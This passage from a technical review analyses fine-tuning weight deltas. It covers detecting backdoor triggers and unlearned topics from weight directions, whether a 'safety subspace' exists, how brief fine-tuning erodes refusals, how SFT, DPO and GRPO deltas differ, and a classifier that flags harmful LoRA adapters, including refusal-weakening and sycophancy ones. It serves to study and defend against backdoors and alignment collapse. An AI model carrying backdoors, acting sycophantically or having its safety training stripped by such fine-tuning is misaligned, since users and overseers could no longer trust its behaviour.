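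If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a secret phrase, the phrase should produce an input with a large component along one of the delta's strong input directions. The delta would then push the activation along the matching output direction. For example, if the activation's cosine with that direction is between −0.1 and 0.2 on ordinary text and 0.5 on the phrase, the method flags the phrase.

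False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. Among n conversations drawn from the same source, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value for a given direction and the same chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this guarantees a rate below 1% after 256,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase is present. They also tested it on models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a topic, where the inputs to detect were questions about that topic.

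| What training introduced | Training method | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, five kinds of trigger | LoRA | 100% for four, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, three kinds of trigger | Full fine-tuning | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, one kind of trigger | PPO with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | Fine-tuning on altered facts | 91% | 1.8% |
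| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | Redirected activations | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | Redirected activations | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report a backdoor detection rate of 93% to 100%, which holds for eight of their nine set-ups. The rate in the ninth was 67%, which they attribute to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appearing in ordinary chat. The rate was much higher in a repeat with other trigger words.

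So the strongest directions reveal a backdoor whether the model was trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. One would expect this if a delta's main directions depend more on what the model was taught than on how it was taught. The direction of the change also matters more than its size. On the five PPO models, a detector that used only how far fine-tuning had moved the activations found between 12% and 97% of triggers, compared with 99% to 100% for the weight directions. The direction that identifies the trigger is not always the very strongest, though. In one PPO model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from all others was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

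A trigger is also unusually easy to find, because it is a narrow addition that ordinary text rarely activates. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore also tried the method on ordinary released models. They passed a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and, for each direction, collected the ten conversations with the highest cosine and the ten with the lowest. A language model then described each direction in at most ten words. The table counts the descriptions that contain certain words.

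| Word in the description | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Translate or translation | 37 | 86 | 24 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Political or politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these differences show up in behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But such descriptions are noisy evidence, since about half to two-thirds of them also mention multilingual text. Describing random directions the same way would show how many of the counts reflect fine-tuning.

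OLMo's public training data allow a more direct check. Midjourney appeared in only about 0.1% of the examples sampled from the SFT and DPO data, yet three directions responded to it. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% of the examples but accounted for only 15 directions, and political content made up 2% to 4% but accounted for none. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that OLMo solves only 8.5% of a set of grade-school maths problems, so the maths data may have changed it little. If so, a delta shows what a model learned from its training data, which can be quite different from what the data contained.

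These deltas also cover all of post-training at once, so the directions probably describe mostly SFT, which is usually the largest stage.

### Directions shared by unrelated tasks

If the base model determines where learning can happen, deltas from unrelated tasks should share directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue for a strong version of this idea in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They claim that models with the same architecture share a small subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their data and initial weights. Their evidence covers more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of Llama 3 8B.

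In the simplest version of their method, they place the matrices that all the models have for one layer side by side, subtract the average column μ, and compute the SVD. The strongest directions form the columns of U. They then rebuild each model's matrix W from those directions alone:

Ŵ = μ + UUᵀ(W − μ)

Most of the variance among the 500 Mistral adapters lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer, although each adapter had learned a different task. If the adapters had used unrelated random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best 16 would have captured only about 1% of the variance. Adapters rebuilt from the shared directions performed well, even on tasks that weren't used to find those directions, while those rebuilt from the leftover directions performed much worse. Rebuilding five vision transformers outside the original set from 16 directions lowered their accuracy from 91.3%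 to 87.8%.

LoRA's random initialization could produce some of this agreement. If one script with a fixed seed trained all 500 rank-16 adapters, their A matrices would share 16 directions before training began. Agreement among the B matrices would be better evidence.

The fully fine-tuned models raise a similar problem, because Kaushik and colleagues decompose their weights rather than their deltas. Subtracting the average column doesn't remove the pretrained weights the models share. For example, if two untouched copies of a model have the weight matrix diag(4, 2), the average column is (2, 1), and subtracting it leaves the columns (2, −1) and (−2, 1) in both. The copies would seem to share a subspace perfectly, although neither was fine-tuned. In the 50 versions of Llama 3 8B, the shared pretrained weights probably account for most of the agreement. Subtracting the starting checkpoint from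 each model first would fix this.

Models trained from scratch avoid the problem because they share no pretrained weights. For nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from scratch on a different dataset, rebuilding them from the shared directions lowered average accuracy only from 81.0% to 77.9%. The result is less impressive the more directions the rebuilt models kept, because a large enough subspace will fit any set of models.

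Kaushik and colleagues also used the shared directions to learn new tasks, training only the coefficients on them. On six language tasks, RoBERTa-Base scored 84.0 on average, compared with 83.7 for LoRA. A vision transformer with 10,000 trainable numbers reached 90.1% on both a set of everyday images and a set of flowers, compared with 92.8% and 98.8% for full training. But Aghajanyan and colleagues had already shown that language models can learn many tasks in a small random subspace, so measuring how much the shared directions add requires a comparison with a random subspace of the same size.

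The nearly orthogonal deltas of task arithmetic could still share a subspace, because two deltas can write to the same output directions in response to different inputs. The base model could supply a limited set of useful directions while the data determine how to combine them. This explanation would also fit the RLVR runs that started from one checkpoint and changed overlapping sets of weights.

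### Looking for a safety subspace

If data determine only the combination, a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests may have no subspace of its own. This matters in practice because further fine-tuning can make a model less safe, and some proposed defences try to prevent this by keeping later updates out of a "safety subspace".

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such a subspace exists in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model from its aligned version, the one its developers had trained to be helpful and harmless, and took the top k output directions of this alignment delta as the columns of U. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and split each new delta Δ into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

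inside = UUᵀΔ, outside = Δ − UUᵀΔ

If these directions were specific to safety, a larger share of the harmful delta than of the maths delta should have fallen within them. Instead, the share grew in proportion to k for both deltas, as it did for random subspaces.

The part of the update in these directions had more effect on behaviour than a random part of the same size, but it increased both maths accuracy and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, in which any update has a large effect.

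They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. The table shows what happened when they kept only the part of the resulting delta that lay in the strongest quarter of the alignment delta's directions, or in a random quarter. Another language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Before | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Whole delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
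| Qwen 1.5B | Maths accuracy | 47% | 53% | 50–52% | 60–61% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.62–1.64 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 3B | Maths accuracy | 61% | 64% | 63–64% | 73% |
| Qwen 3B | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.50–1.55 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 7B | Maths accuracy | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 7B | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40–1.41 | 1.96 |

The two smaller models fit the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues fairly well. In Qwen 7B, however, the strongest quarter of the directions added more harmfulness than a random quarter but no more maths ability, which looks like some separation between the two. The difference could be noise, because harmfulness in this model was 1.67 with 99% of the directions kept and 1.96 with all of them, and it is hard to believe that the last 1% caused that rise.

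Removing the strongest directions did not work as a defence. Maths accuracy fell faster than when Ponkshe and colleagues removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the top directions of the deltas with each other, in case safety had a subspace elsewhere. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. The maths and harmful deltas overlapped most, and the alignment delta overlapped less with either. However, the maths and harmful runs both started from the aligned model, whereas the alignment run started from the base model, so the shared starting checkpoint alone could have raised their overlap. That explanation doesn't apply to a second set of models, which were tuned only on safe answers. In those models, the maths delta overlapped more with the safety delta than the harmful delta did.

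The loss seems to matter little to these results, because Ponkshe and colleagues report the same pattern in a model whose safety training used only DPO. NeurIPS lists the paper under the broader title *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, which omits the word "linearly", a useful limit on the claim. The projections also restrict only what a delta writes, not which inputs it responds to. Two deltas could write to the same outputs for quite different prompts, and a projection on the input side might separate them.

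### Safety as a few sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety does depend on a small subspace. They define it by how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each direction in weight space, rather than by how far training moved the weights. For a small weight change Δ, the loss of safety is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix computed on safe answers. If a few directions dominate F, a random change would almost entirely miss them, and fine-tuning on harmless data should preserve safety. Yet Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 100 steps on ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals.

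Their explanation is that training can start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend into them. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

The first term may have no component in the sensitive subspace, while the second, which grows as t², does. Safety loss is quadratic in that component, so it grows as t⁴.

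A model with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. Suppose the new task's loss is −a − ab and safety loss is 50b². At a = b = 0, the gradient has no component along b, so the first step doesn't change safety loss. But as a grows, the gradient along b grows too, and b reaches about t²/2 after training for time t. At t = 0.1, b is about 0.005 and safety loss is about 0.00125. At t = 0.2, b is about 0.02 and safety loss is about 0.02, so doubling the training time multiplies safety loss by about 16.

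Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but one condition is that the curvature pushes training into the sensitive subspace by at least a set amount. They did not measure this push because doing so would take too much computation. The proof also covers only a short period near the start of training and assumes that the aligned model is already optimal for safety, so that any movement along a sensitive direction reduces safety.

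Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory. They found that the Fisher matrices for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B had a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, as the theory requires. But they estimated each matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. If each answer supplies one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of the low rank comes from the small sample.

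The researchers then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the compressed deltas. Two of the datasets, on risky financial advice and bad medical advice, cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. These two datasets made the models about as harmful as openly harmful data did. After full fine-tuning, their overlap scores were also similar to those of the harmful data and well above those of harmless datasets. This fits the idea that different kinds of harmful training data change the same sensitive part of the base model, though similar scores don't prove that the deltas point in the same direction.

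The delta's size could again explain the differences in score. The overlap score grows with the square of the delta's norm, so doubling the delta's length without changing its direction quadruples the score. One dataset of 100 ordinary instructions, selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, damaged safety without a clearly higher score. Two of the harmless datasets also had only 100 examples, so the low score may just reflect a short run. Dividing the score by the squared norm would separate direction from size. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, which Springer and colleagues attribute to the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found.

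The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the largest part of a delta isn't necessarily the part that damages safety. For example, if 1% of a delta's squared size lies in directions a thousand times as sensitive as the rest, that 1% does about ten times as much damage as the other 99%. Someone who ranked the delta's directions by strength could miss that 1% completely, and would need the base model's sensitivities as well as the delta to find it.

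## Whether losses differ when data and starting point are the same

Isolating the effect of the loss requires training the same model on the same text with different losses. Nikolich and colleagues come closest to this, comparing six losses. Two of the alternatives to SFT gave almost the same delta as SFT, and two others changed its direction substantially. DPO's delta was almost unrelated to SFT's, but DPO also used a different learning rate and far less data.

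### Six losses on one set of solutions

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each maths problem, and an automatic check gave each solution a reward r of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Nikolich and colleagues then trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices. If ℓ = −log p(y|x) is the SFT loss for one solution, the six losses work as follows:

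- SFT adds up ℓ over all the solutions.
- RFT adds up ℓ over the correct solutions only.
- RIFT multiplies ℓ by 1 − λr, where λ is a constant.
- Offline GRPO multiplies ℓ by r − r̄ + 0.1, where r̄ is the average reward for that problem.
- DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token.
- DPO compares a correct solution with a wrong one.

The table compares the deltas with SFT's after 1,000 steps. The angle is the median, over 144 matrices, of the smallest principal angle between the two deltas' top ten output directions. The last two columns give the average absolute cosine between the single strongest directions. Their ranges also cover comparisons with RFT and RIFT.

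| Loss | Cosine with SFT | Smallest angle | Strongest output direction | Strongest input direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.977 | 6.7° | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| RIFT | 0.967 | 8.2° | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 18.5° | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DFT | 0.57 | 26.7° | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 54.6° | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same pattern.

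Nikolich and colleagues conclude that filtering or weighting solutions by reward hardly changes what SFT does. But their dataset may have contained few problems on which these losses differ. A DPO pair needs a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, and the roughly 75,000 solutions, four per problem, yielded only about 1,800 pairs. If each problem with both kinds of solution supplied one pair, about nine in ten problems had solutions that were all correct or all wrong. When all four are correct, RFT is identical to SFT, and RIFT differs only by a constant factor. A dataset in which half the solutions to each problem were wrong would be a harder test.

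Offline GRPO resembles SFT partly because the 0.1 in its weight adds a tenth of the SFT loss to every solution. When all four solutions to a problem are correct, r − r̄ is zero and only this SFT term remains. When two of the four are correct, the weights are 0.6 for the correct solutions and −0.4 for the wrong ones, so the contrast between them dominates. Nikolich and colleagues also report that 67% of offline GRPO's delta is orthogonal to SFT's, which restates the cosine of 0.74, since √(1 − 0.74²) is 0.67. In squared length, the orthogonal part is 45%.

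DFT changes the direction more than offline GRPO does, although it ignores the rewards and differs from SFT by a single factor. This is probably because that factor shifts training towards different tokens. SFT pushes up the logit of the example's next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, while DFT pushes it up in proportion to p(1 − p). SFT therefore pushes a token with probability 0.01 about twice as hard as one with probability 0.5, whereas DFT pushes the likelier token about 25 times as hard as the unlikely one.

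DPO's delta has more in common with SFT's than "orthogonal" suggests. Its strongest input direction has an absolute cosine of 0.66 to 0.70 with those of the SFT-like losses. All the adapters started from the same random A, whose 32 rows limit the available input directions, but two random directions within such a space would have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.14. DPO therefore seems to respond to similar inputs but change the outputs differently.

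### How much a new seed or learning rate changes

These cosines need a comparison with repeated runs of the same loss. Runs with two different seeds had a cosine of at most 0.36, because LoRA initializes its A matrix randomly. By that measure, changing the seed changes the weights more than switching from SFT to DFT or offline GRPO.

Other LoRA experiments also show that the weights can differ greatly between seeds while the models do nearly the same thing. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which uses LoRA in models that predict brain activity, reports a cosine of 0.026 between the weights from different seeds, but a correlation of 0.93 between the changes in the models' predictions. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), image–text models fine-tuned under different seeds had deltas with cosines of 0.14 to 0.24, while the changes in how strongly each model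 matched images to text prompts had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97.

The strongest output direction is a better basis for comparing losses, because it agreed at 0.99 between Nikolich and colleagues' seeds. Offline GRPO agreed with the SFT-like losses at only about 0.8, and DFT at about 0.65, so both differ from SFT by much more than a new seed does. Both also used the same solutions, learning rate and number of steps as SFT, so the loss is the most likely cause. RFT and RIFT differ from SFT by about as much as a new seed does. With only two seeds, though, how much results vary between seeds is uncertain.

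The learning rate also has a large effect. Raising it tenfold for SFT gave a delta with about three times the norm of the original and a cosine of about 0.55 to it, so the higher rate changed the direction of the delta as well as its size. Switching from SFT to DFT does change the delta, but no more than switching from one plausible learning rate to another.

Full fine-tuning has no random A, but seeds can still matter a lot. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) fine-tuned a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among given answers and doesn't generate text. When runs used the same data and settings but different seeds, their weight changes had an average cosine of 0.42. Each run moved the weights by about 0.44% of their norm, and two runs with different seeds ended up 0.47% apart, slightly further from each other than from the starting checkpoint.

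Changing the training data made almost no difference to this figure. The average cosine between runs with different recipes was 0.41, although their abilities differed sharply. For example, one recipe added questions with scrambled option names, which raised accuracy on such questions from 33% to 82%. To find the part of the delta responsible, Khan and colleagues subtracted a plain run with the same seed and compared the remainders across seeds. If each remainder consists of a fixed part s and independent noise n, the expected cosine is roughly

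‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

which is the fixed part's share of the squared length. The measured cosine was 0.04, compared with 0.02 for a control that paired different recipes. So a few per cent of the remainder at most was specific to the recipe, yet accuracy had risen by about 50 points.

All of these models used the same loss, so they can't be used to measure how much the choice of loss affects the weight changes. Their noise level does suggest that this effect would be hard to measure in full fine-tuning. With this much noise, a cosine of 0.4 between an SFT delta and a DPO delta would be no evidence of a difference between the losses, and even equal cosines within and between losses wouldn't rule out an important difference. The noise level in a large language model could be quite different, so a study of losses would need its own repeated runs.

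### What DPO's separate delta could mean

DPO is the hardest of the six losses to interpret because its learning rate and data also differed. Higher learning rates made it diverge, so Nikolich and colleagues used 5×10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate for the others. It also had about a fortieth as many rows of data. If a batch held 32 pairs, DPO training went through its data about 18 times in 1,000 steps, while training with the other losses covered less than half of theirs. Nikolich and colleagues still describe the comparison in their conference abstract as "same data, same model, same everything". They are more careful in the paper, where they leave a comparison at matched learning rates to future work.

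The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain DPO's low cosine. A tenfold change in learning rate left SFT's delta with a cosine of 0.55, far above DPO's 0.06. If the learning rate and the remaining causes turned the delta in unrelated directions, their cosines would roughly multiply, and the remaining causes would account for a cosine of about 0.11. That is still a very large turn, but it combines the effects of the loss and the smaller dataset. Training SFT on DPO's preferred solutions, at DPO's learning rate and for the same number of passes, would separate these two effects. Nikolich and colleagues already have SFT runs at that learning rate, so they could take a first step without new training.

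Accuracy seems at first to show that DPO learned something better. In the main comparison, it solved 93.5% of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, while the other five losses solved 87% to 88%. The conference abstract presents DPO as the only loss that is "meaningfully more accurate". But a second set of adapters from the same study, which includes the untuned model, suggests a different interpretation:

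| Model | Grade-school problems | Competition problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.0% | 5 |
| DPO | 94.2% | 4 |
| Online GRPO | 93.7% | 6 |
| Online DAPO | 93.3% | 5 |
| SFT | 87.6% | 2 |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3% | 2 |

DPO left the model about as accurate as before, while SFT and offline GRPO made it less accurate. The norm of DPO's delta was about a thirteenth of SFT's, so DPO may have changed the weights too little to hurt accuracy. The differences on the competition problems are mostly noise, since DPO solved nine of the 30 with the first set of adapters and four with the second. Testing an SFT checkpoint whose weights had moved no further than DPO's would show whether DPO's loss or its small weight change preserved accuracy.

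Nikolich and colleagues also compared the activations of different models. In the later layers, DPO's similarity to offline GRPO and DFT fell to about 0.45, on a scale where 1 means that two models arrange the same prompts identically. SFT and RIFT stayed above 0.99. DPO could have changed the model's processing in an unusual way, or the other losses could have changed it while DPO did not. Including the untuned model in the comparison would show which explanation is correct.

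The evidence that a loss barrier separates DPO's solution from the others is weaker. On the straight line from RIFT to DPO, the reported losses are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, the last being DPO's own loss. They rise towards DPO, whereas a barrier would appear as a peak between the two models. The test also required the final answer immediately after the problem, which disadvantages the DPO model because it tends to write long solutions before answering.

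Shiromani's small-model experiments control better for distance, and in them DPO had higher leverage than SFT at equal displacement. At a displacement of 0.001, DPO's leverage stayed between 90 and 194 when Shiromani changed the batch size, schedule, training software, preference data, starting model or form of the loss. SFT's leverage was 35 to 59 at displacements of 0.0013 to 0.0014, where DPO's would also be slightly lower than at 0.001. The loss therefore seems to affect how strongly a weight change of a given size alters the predictions, at least in this model. The mixed results at 7 billion parameters, and the much higher leverage of the full OLMo 2 recipe, make it doubtful that DPO has a characteristic leverage.

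### Training on the model's own answers

Nikolich and colleagues also ran ordinary, online GRPO to test the effect of on-policy sampling, which offline GRPO lacks. The cosine similarity between its weight change and SFT's was 0.025, compared with 0.74 for offline GRPO, and the norm of its weight change was about a tenth of SFT's. They attribute the difference to on-policy sampling, since both versions of GRPO weight solutions by comparing their rewards within a group.

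Sampling is a plausible cause, but the runs also differed in other ways. The online run lasted 600 steps instead of 1,000. The paper gives the online run's learning rate as 10⁻⁶ in one place and 10⁻⁵ in another, while SFT and offline GRPO used 5×10⁻⁶. Offline GRPO also includes the small SFT term, which makes it more similar to SFT.

The bigger problem is that a near-zero cosine could be run-to-run variation, and there is no second online GRPO run with a different seed to check this. The closest substitute is a run with DAPO, a similar on-policy algorithm. Its cosine with online GRPO was −0.16, so the two deltas were no more alike than either was to SFT. If on-policy reinforcement learning had a characteristic direction in these experiments, the two deltas should have pointed in similar directions. They could still share something that the overall cosine doesn't capture, such as which weights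 changed, as in Zhu and colleagues' RLVR runs.

The choice of optimiser can also make two reward-trained deltas nearly unrelated. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that earn higher rewards. When both methods started from the same model, the cosine between their deltas was about 0.0001 for both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Two random vectors with that many dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.00002, so the deltas still agree a little. The paper's theory predicts a value of about 0.00016 if roughly 100 directions matter for the task and most of the movement from evolution strategies is irrelevant to it.

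Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, looked for a consistent difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in 12 sequences of released and research models. They write each delta in terms of the singular directions of the starting weights W = UΣVᵀ:

P = UᵀΔWV

The diagonal of P changes the strength of W's existing links, and the other entries link W's input directions to different output directions. If W isn't square, part of the delta can also lie outside these directions. The diagonal didn't cleanly separate SFT from reinforcement learning, as it should have if SFT worked mainly by changing existing strengths and reinforcement learning didn't. Qi and colleagues found that SFT and reinforcement learning deltas from the same base were only weakly aligned, but they found no other clear differences between the algorithms.

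They also removed the diagonal part and tested the models on maths. In 24 of 25 cases, accuracy stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's, which is unsurprising because the diagonal is usually a very small part of the delta. The exception, an SFT run that distilled DeepSeek-R1 into a 1.5-billion-parameter model, lost 20.3 points. This shows that existing strengths can matter after heavy SFT, but removing the diagonal hardly affected the other SFT runs, so the effect isn't a reliable mark of SFT.

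### Changes in activations

Differences between losses might be easier to find in what the model computes than in its weights. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT rewrites a model's internal representation of a behaviour, while DPO mostly keeps that representation and changes how the model uses it. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief).

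Wang and colleagues measure activations, not weight deltas. For each behaviour, a classifier picks a small set of feed-forward units whose activity predicts it. The main directions of variation in those units form a "behavioural" subspace. They compare the base model's subspace with each trained model's, using the overlap formula that other researchers apply to weights. A second version measures how much each unit contributes to its layer's output, which also depends on activations.

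Averaged over the four combinations of behaviour and direction, the overlap with the base model was 0.94 for DPO and 0.75 for SFT, with mean principal angles of 7.6° and 25°. When DPO followed SFT, the overlap stayed low, at 0.60 to 0.72. These values aren't comparable with overlaps between weight deltas, because the subspaces lie within a few dozen selected units. For example, two random 5-dimensional subspaces among 26 units would have an overlap of 0.19.

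All the runs started from the same base model and used data constructed the same way for each behaviour, but the models learned very different amounts. Each pair of numbers in the table is for the model trained to show more of the behaviour and the one trained to show less. Wang and colleagues report two behaviour scores for each model.

| Behaviour | Loss | Overlap with base | First behaviour score | Second behaviour score |
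|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.37 |
| Repetition | DPO | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.40, 0.43 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | 0.77, 0.80 | 0.89, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.47, 0.44 |

Training in opposite directions with SFT produced clearly different models on three of the four comparisons, with gaps of 0.32 to 0.44. With DPO, every gap was below 0.04, and one was in the wrong direction. DPO may therefore have preserved the base model's subspace because it barely taught the model the intended behaviour.

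"Rewriting" also seems too strong a word for what SFT did, because the old representation had shifted but was still mostly usable. Wang and colleagues found that after SFT, the base model's subspace separated examples with and without the behaviour 81% to 97% as well as the subspace calculated from the trained model. A fairer test of whether DPO preserves the old representation better would compare SFT and DPO checkpoints that had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

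## Whether an unknown delta reveals its objective

In the comparisons so far, researchers already knew how each model was trained. Someone who receives an adapter without that information has to infer it from the delta. This is harder because different training setups can produce the same pattern. Reinforcement learning tends to leave many weights unchanged, but so does SFT at a low learning rate when the weights are stored only in bf16. A low stable rank could come from on-policy distillation or just from using LoRA.

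Rare objectives are especially hard to identify. Suppose 90% of RLVR deltas leave at least a third of the weights unchanged, but only 10% of SFT deltas do. In a collection of 5% RLVR models and 95% SFT models, 4.5% of all the models are RLVR models with such a delta, and 9.5% are SFT models with one. A model with such a delta therefore has only a 32% chance of being an RLVR model.

A classifier that combines many measurements might do better. Paul built one for LoRA adapters and reports perfect results.

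### A classifier for LoRA adapters

Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each adapter changes the query and value matrices in all 28 layers, 56 matrices in total. The training data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of answer pairs that people compared for helpfulness or harmlessness.

| Group | How Paul made it | Adapters | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | SFT on the preferred answers | 10 | Random seed |
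| Reversed harmlessness | DPO | 8 | 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Reversed helpfulness | DPO | 6 | 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Weakened refusal | Steering vectors | 6 | Strength |
| Sycophancy | Steering vectors | 4 | Kept for a later test |
| From an earlier trial | DPO | 4 | Mixed |

The steering adapters were built without training. A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of text, and adding it to the activations can push the model towards one kind of behaviour. Paul computed these differences for each layer, decomposed them with the SVD and wrote the result into LoRA's two matrices.

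He then calculated three kinds of numbers for each of the adapter's 56 matrices. The first kind measures size, with metrics including the Frobenius norm and the largest singular values. The second measures how evenly the strength is spread, with metrics including stable rank and effective rank. The third measures direction, as the cosine between the adapter's strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter.

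A logistic regression turns these numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, into a probability:

probability = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b)

Here σ is again the logistic function. Paul fitted the coefficients w and the constant b on 70% of the adapters and tested them on the other 30%.

He scored the classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Suppose two harmful adapters score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful adapter scores higher in three of the four pairs of one harmful and one healthy adapter, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, ranking every harmful adapter above every healthy one gives 1, and the reverse gives 0.

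The classifier separated healthy adapters from all the others with an AUC of 1.00. It had the same AUC for every pair of the healthy, reversed-harmlessness, reversed-helpfulness and weakened-refusal groups. Direction mattered most, with an average coefficient ten times that of the rank measures and thirty times that of the size measures. In the earlier trial, the norm, stable rank and effective rank of a 600-step DPO adapter were all within 4% of the healthy average, yet a classifier recognised it from the pattern across layers.

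### What the perfect scores rest on

The tests were very small, with two to five adapters per group. The comparison between the two DPO groups used five test adapters, presumably three from one group and two from the other. With that split, a classifier that ranked the adapters at random would reach an AUC of 1.00 one time in ten.

The small numbers also undermine Paul's more specific conclusion that query matrices show that something changed, while value matrices show what changed. For this comparison, the query matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.50, the value matrices alone 0.83 and both together 1.00. With six pairs, these scores mean that three, five and six pairs were in the right order, so the value matrices alone did only one pair worse than both together.

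The other results are unlikely to be due to luck. The test of healthy adapters against all the others used 11 adapters. If three of them were healthy, a random ordering would have a 1 in 165 chance of separating them perfectly from the rest. It is still unclear what the classifier learned to recognise.

For the two DPO groups, the classifier may have learned to recognise two particular runs. All the adapters in these groups had the same seed, learning rate and batch size, and each group had its own fixed set of 200 examples. Within a group, little varied except the number of steps. An adapter trained for 600 steps could be in the test set while very similar adapters trained for 300 and 1,000 steps were in the training set. A new seed can sharply change the direction of a LoRA delta, so the real test would be an adapter whose seed the classifier had never seen. Paul's direction measures might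 work better than most on a new seed, because they use output directions, which agreed closely across seeds in Nikolich and colleagues' experiments.

The same problem affects what Paul considers his strongest result, a principal component analysis of the DPO deltas. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. Paul treated each delta as a vector of about 352 million numbers. The first component explained 20.6% of the variance, separated reversed harmlessness from reversed helpfulness perfectly, and had almost no correlation with the number of steps (−0.06). The second component had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of steps but hardly separated the groups. Paul had fixed his hypotheses in advance and expected the opposite order.

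But almost any two runs can produce this pattern. Suppose two runs move the weights in straight lines at right angles, and we save each one at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the start. The deltas are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) for one run, and (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) for the other. The first principal component points along (1, −1) and explains 87.5% of the variance. It separates the runs perfectly and has no correlation with distance. The second component points along (1, 1), increases linearly with distance and can't separate the runs.

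This example holds whatever the reason the runs went in different directions. Different datasets would cause this, and different seeds might too. Paul's analysis shows that reversing helpfulness and reversing harmlessness moved the weights in different directions in these runs. To show that each direction comes from the dataset, he would need to train on each dataset with several seeds.

### Method and harm are mixed together

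The two DPO groups have the same loss, so telling them apart means identifying the data. The loss differs only between the healthy adapters and the DPO adapters, but the preferences differ there too:

| | Ordinary preferences | Reversed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10 adapters | None |
| DPO | None | 18 adapters |

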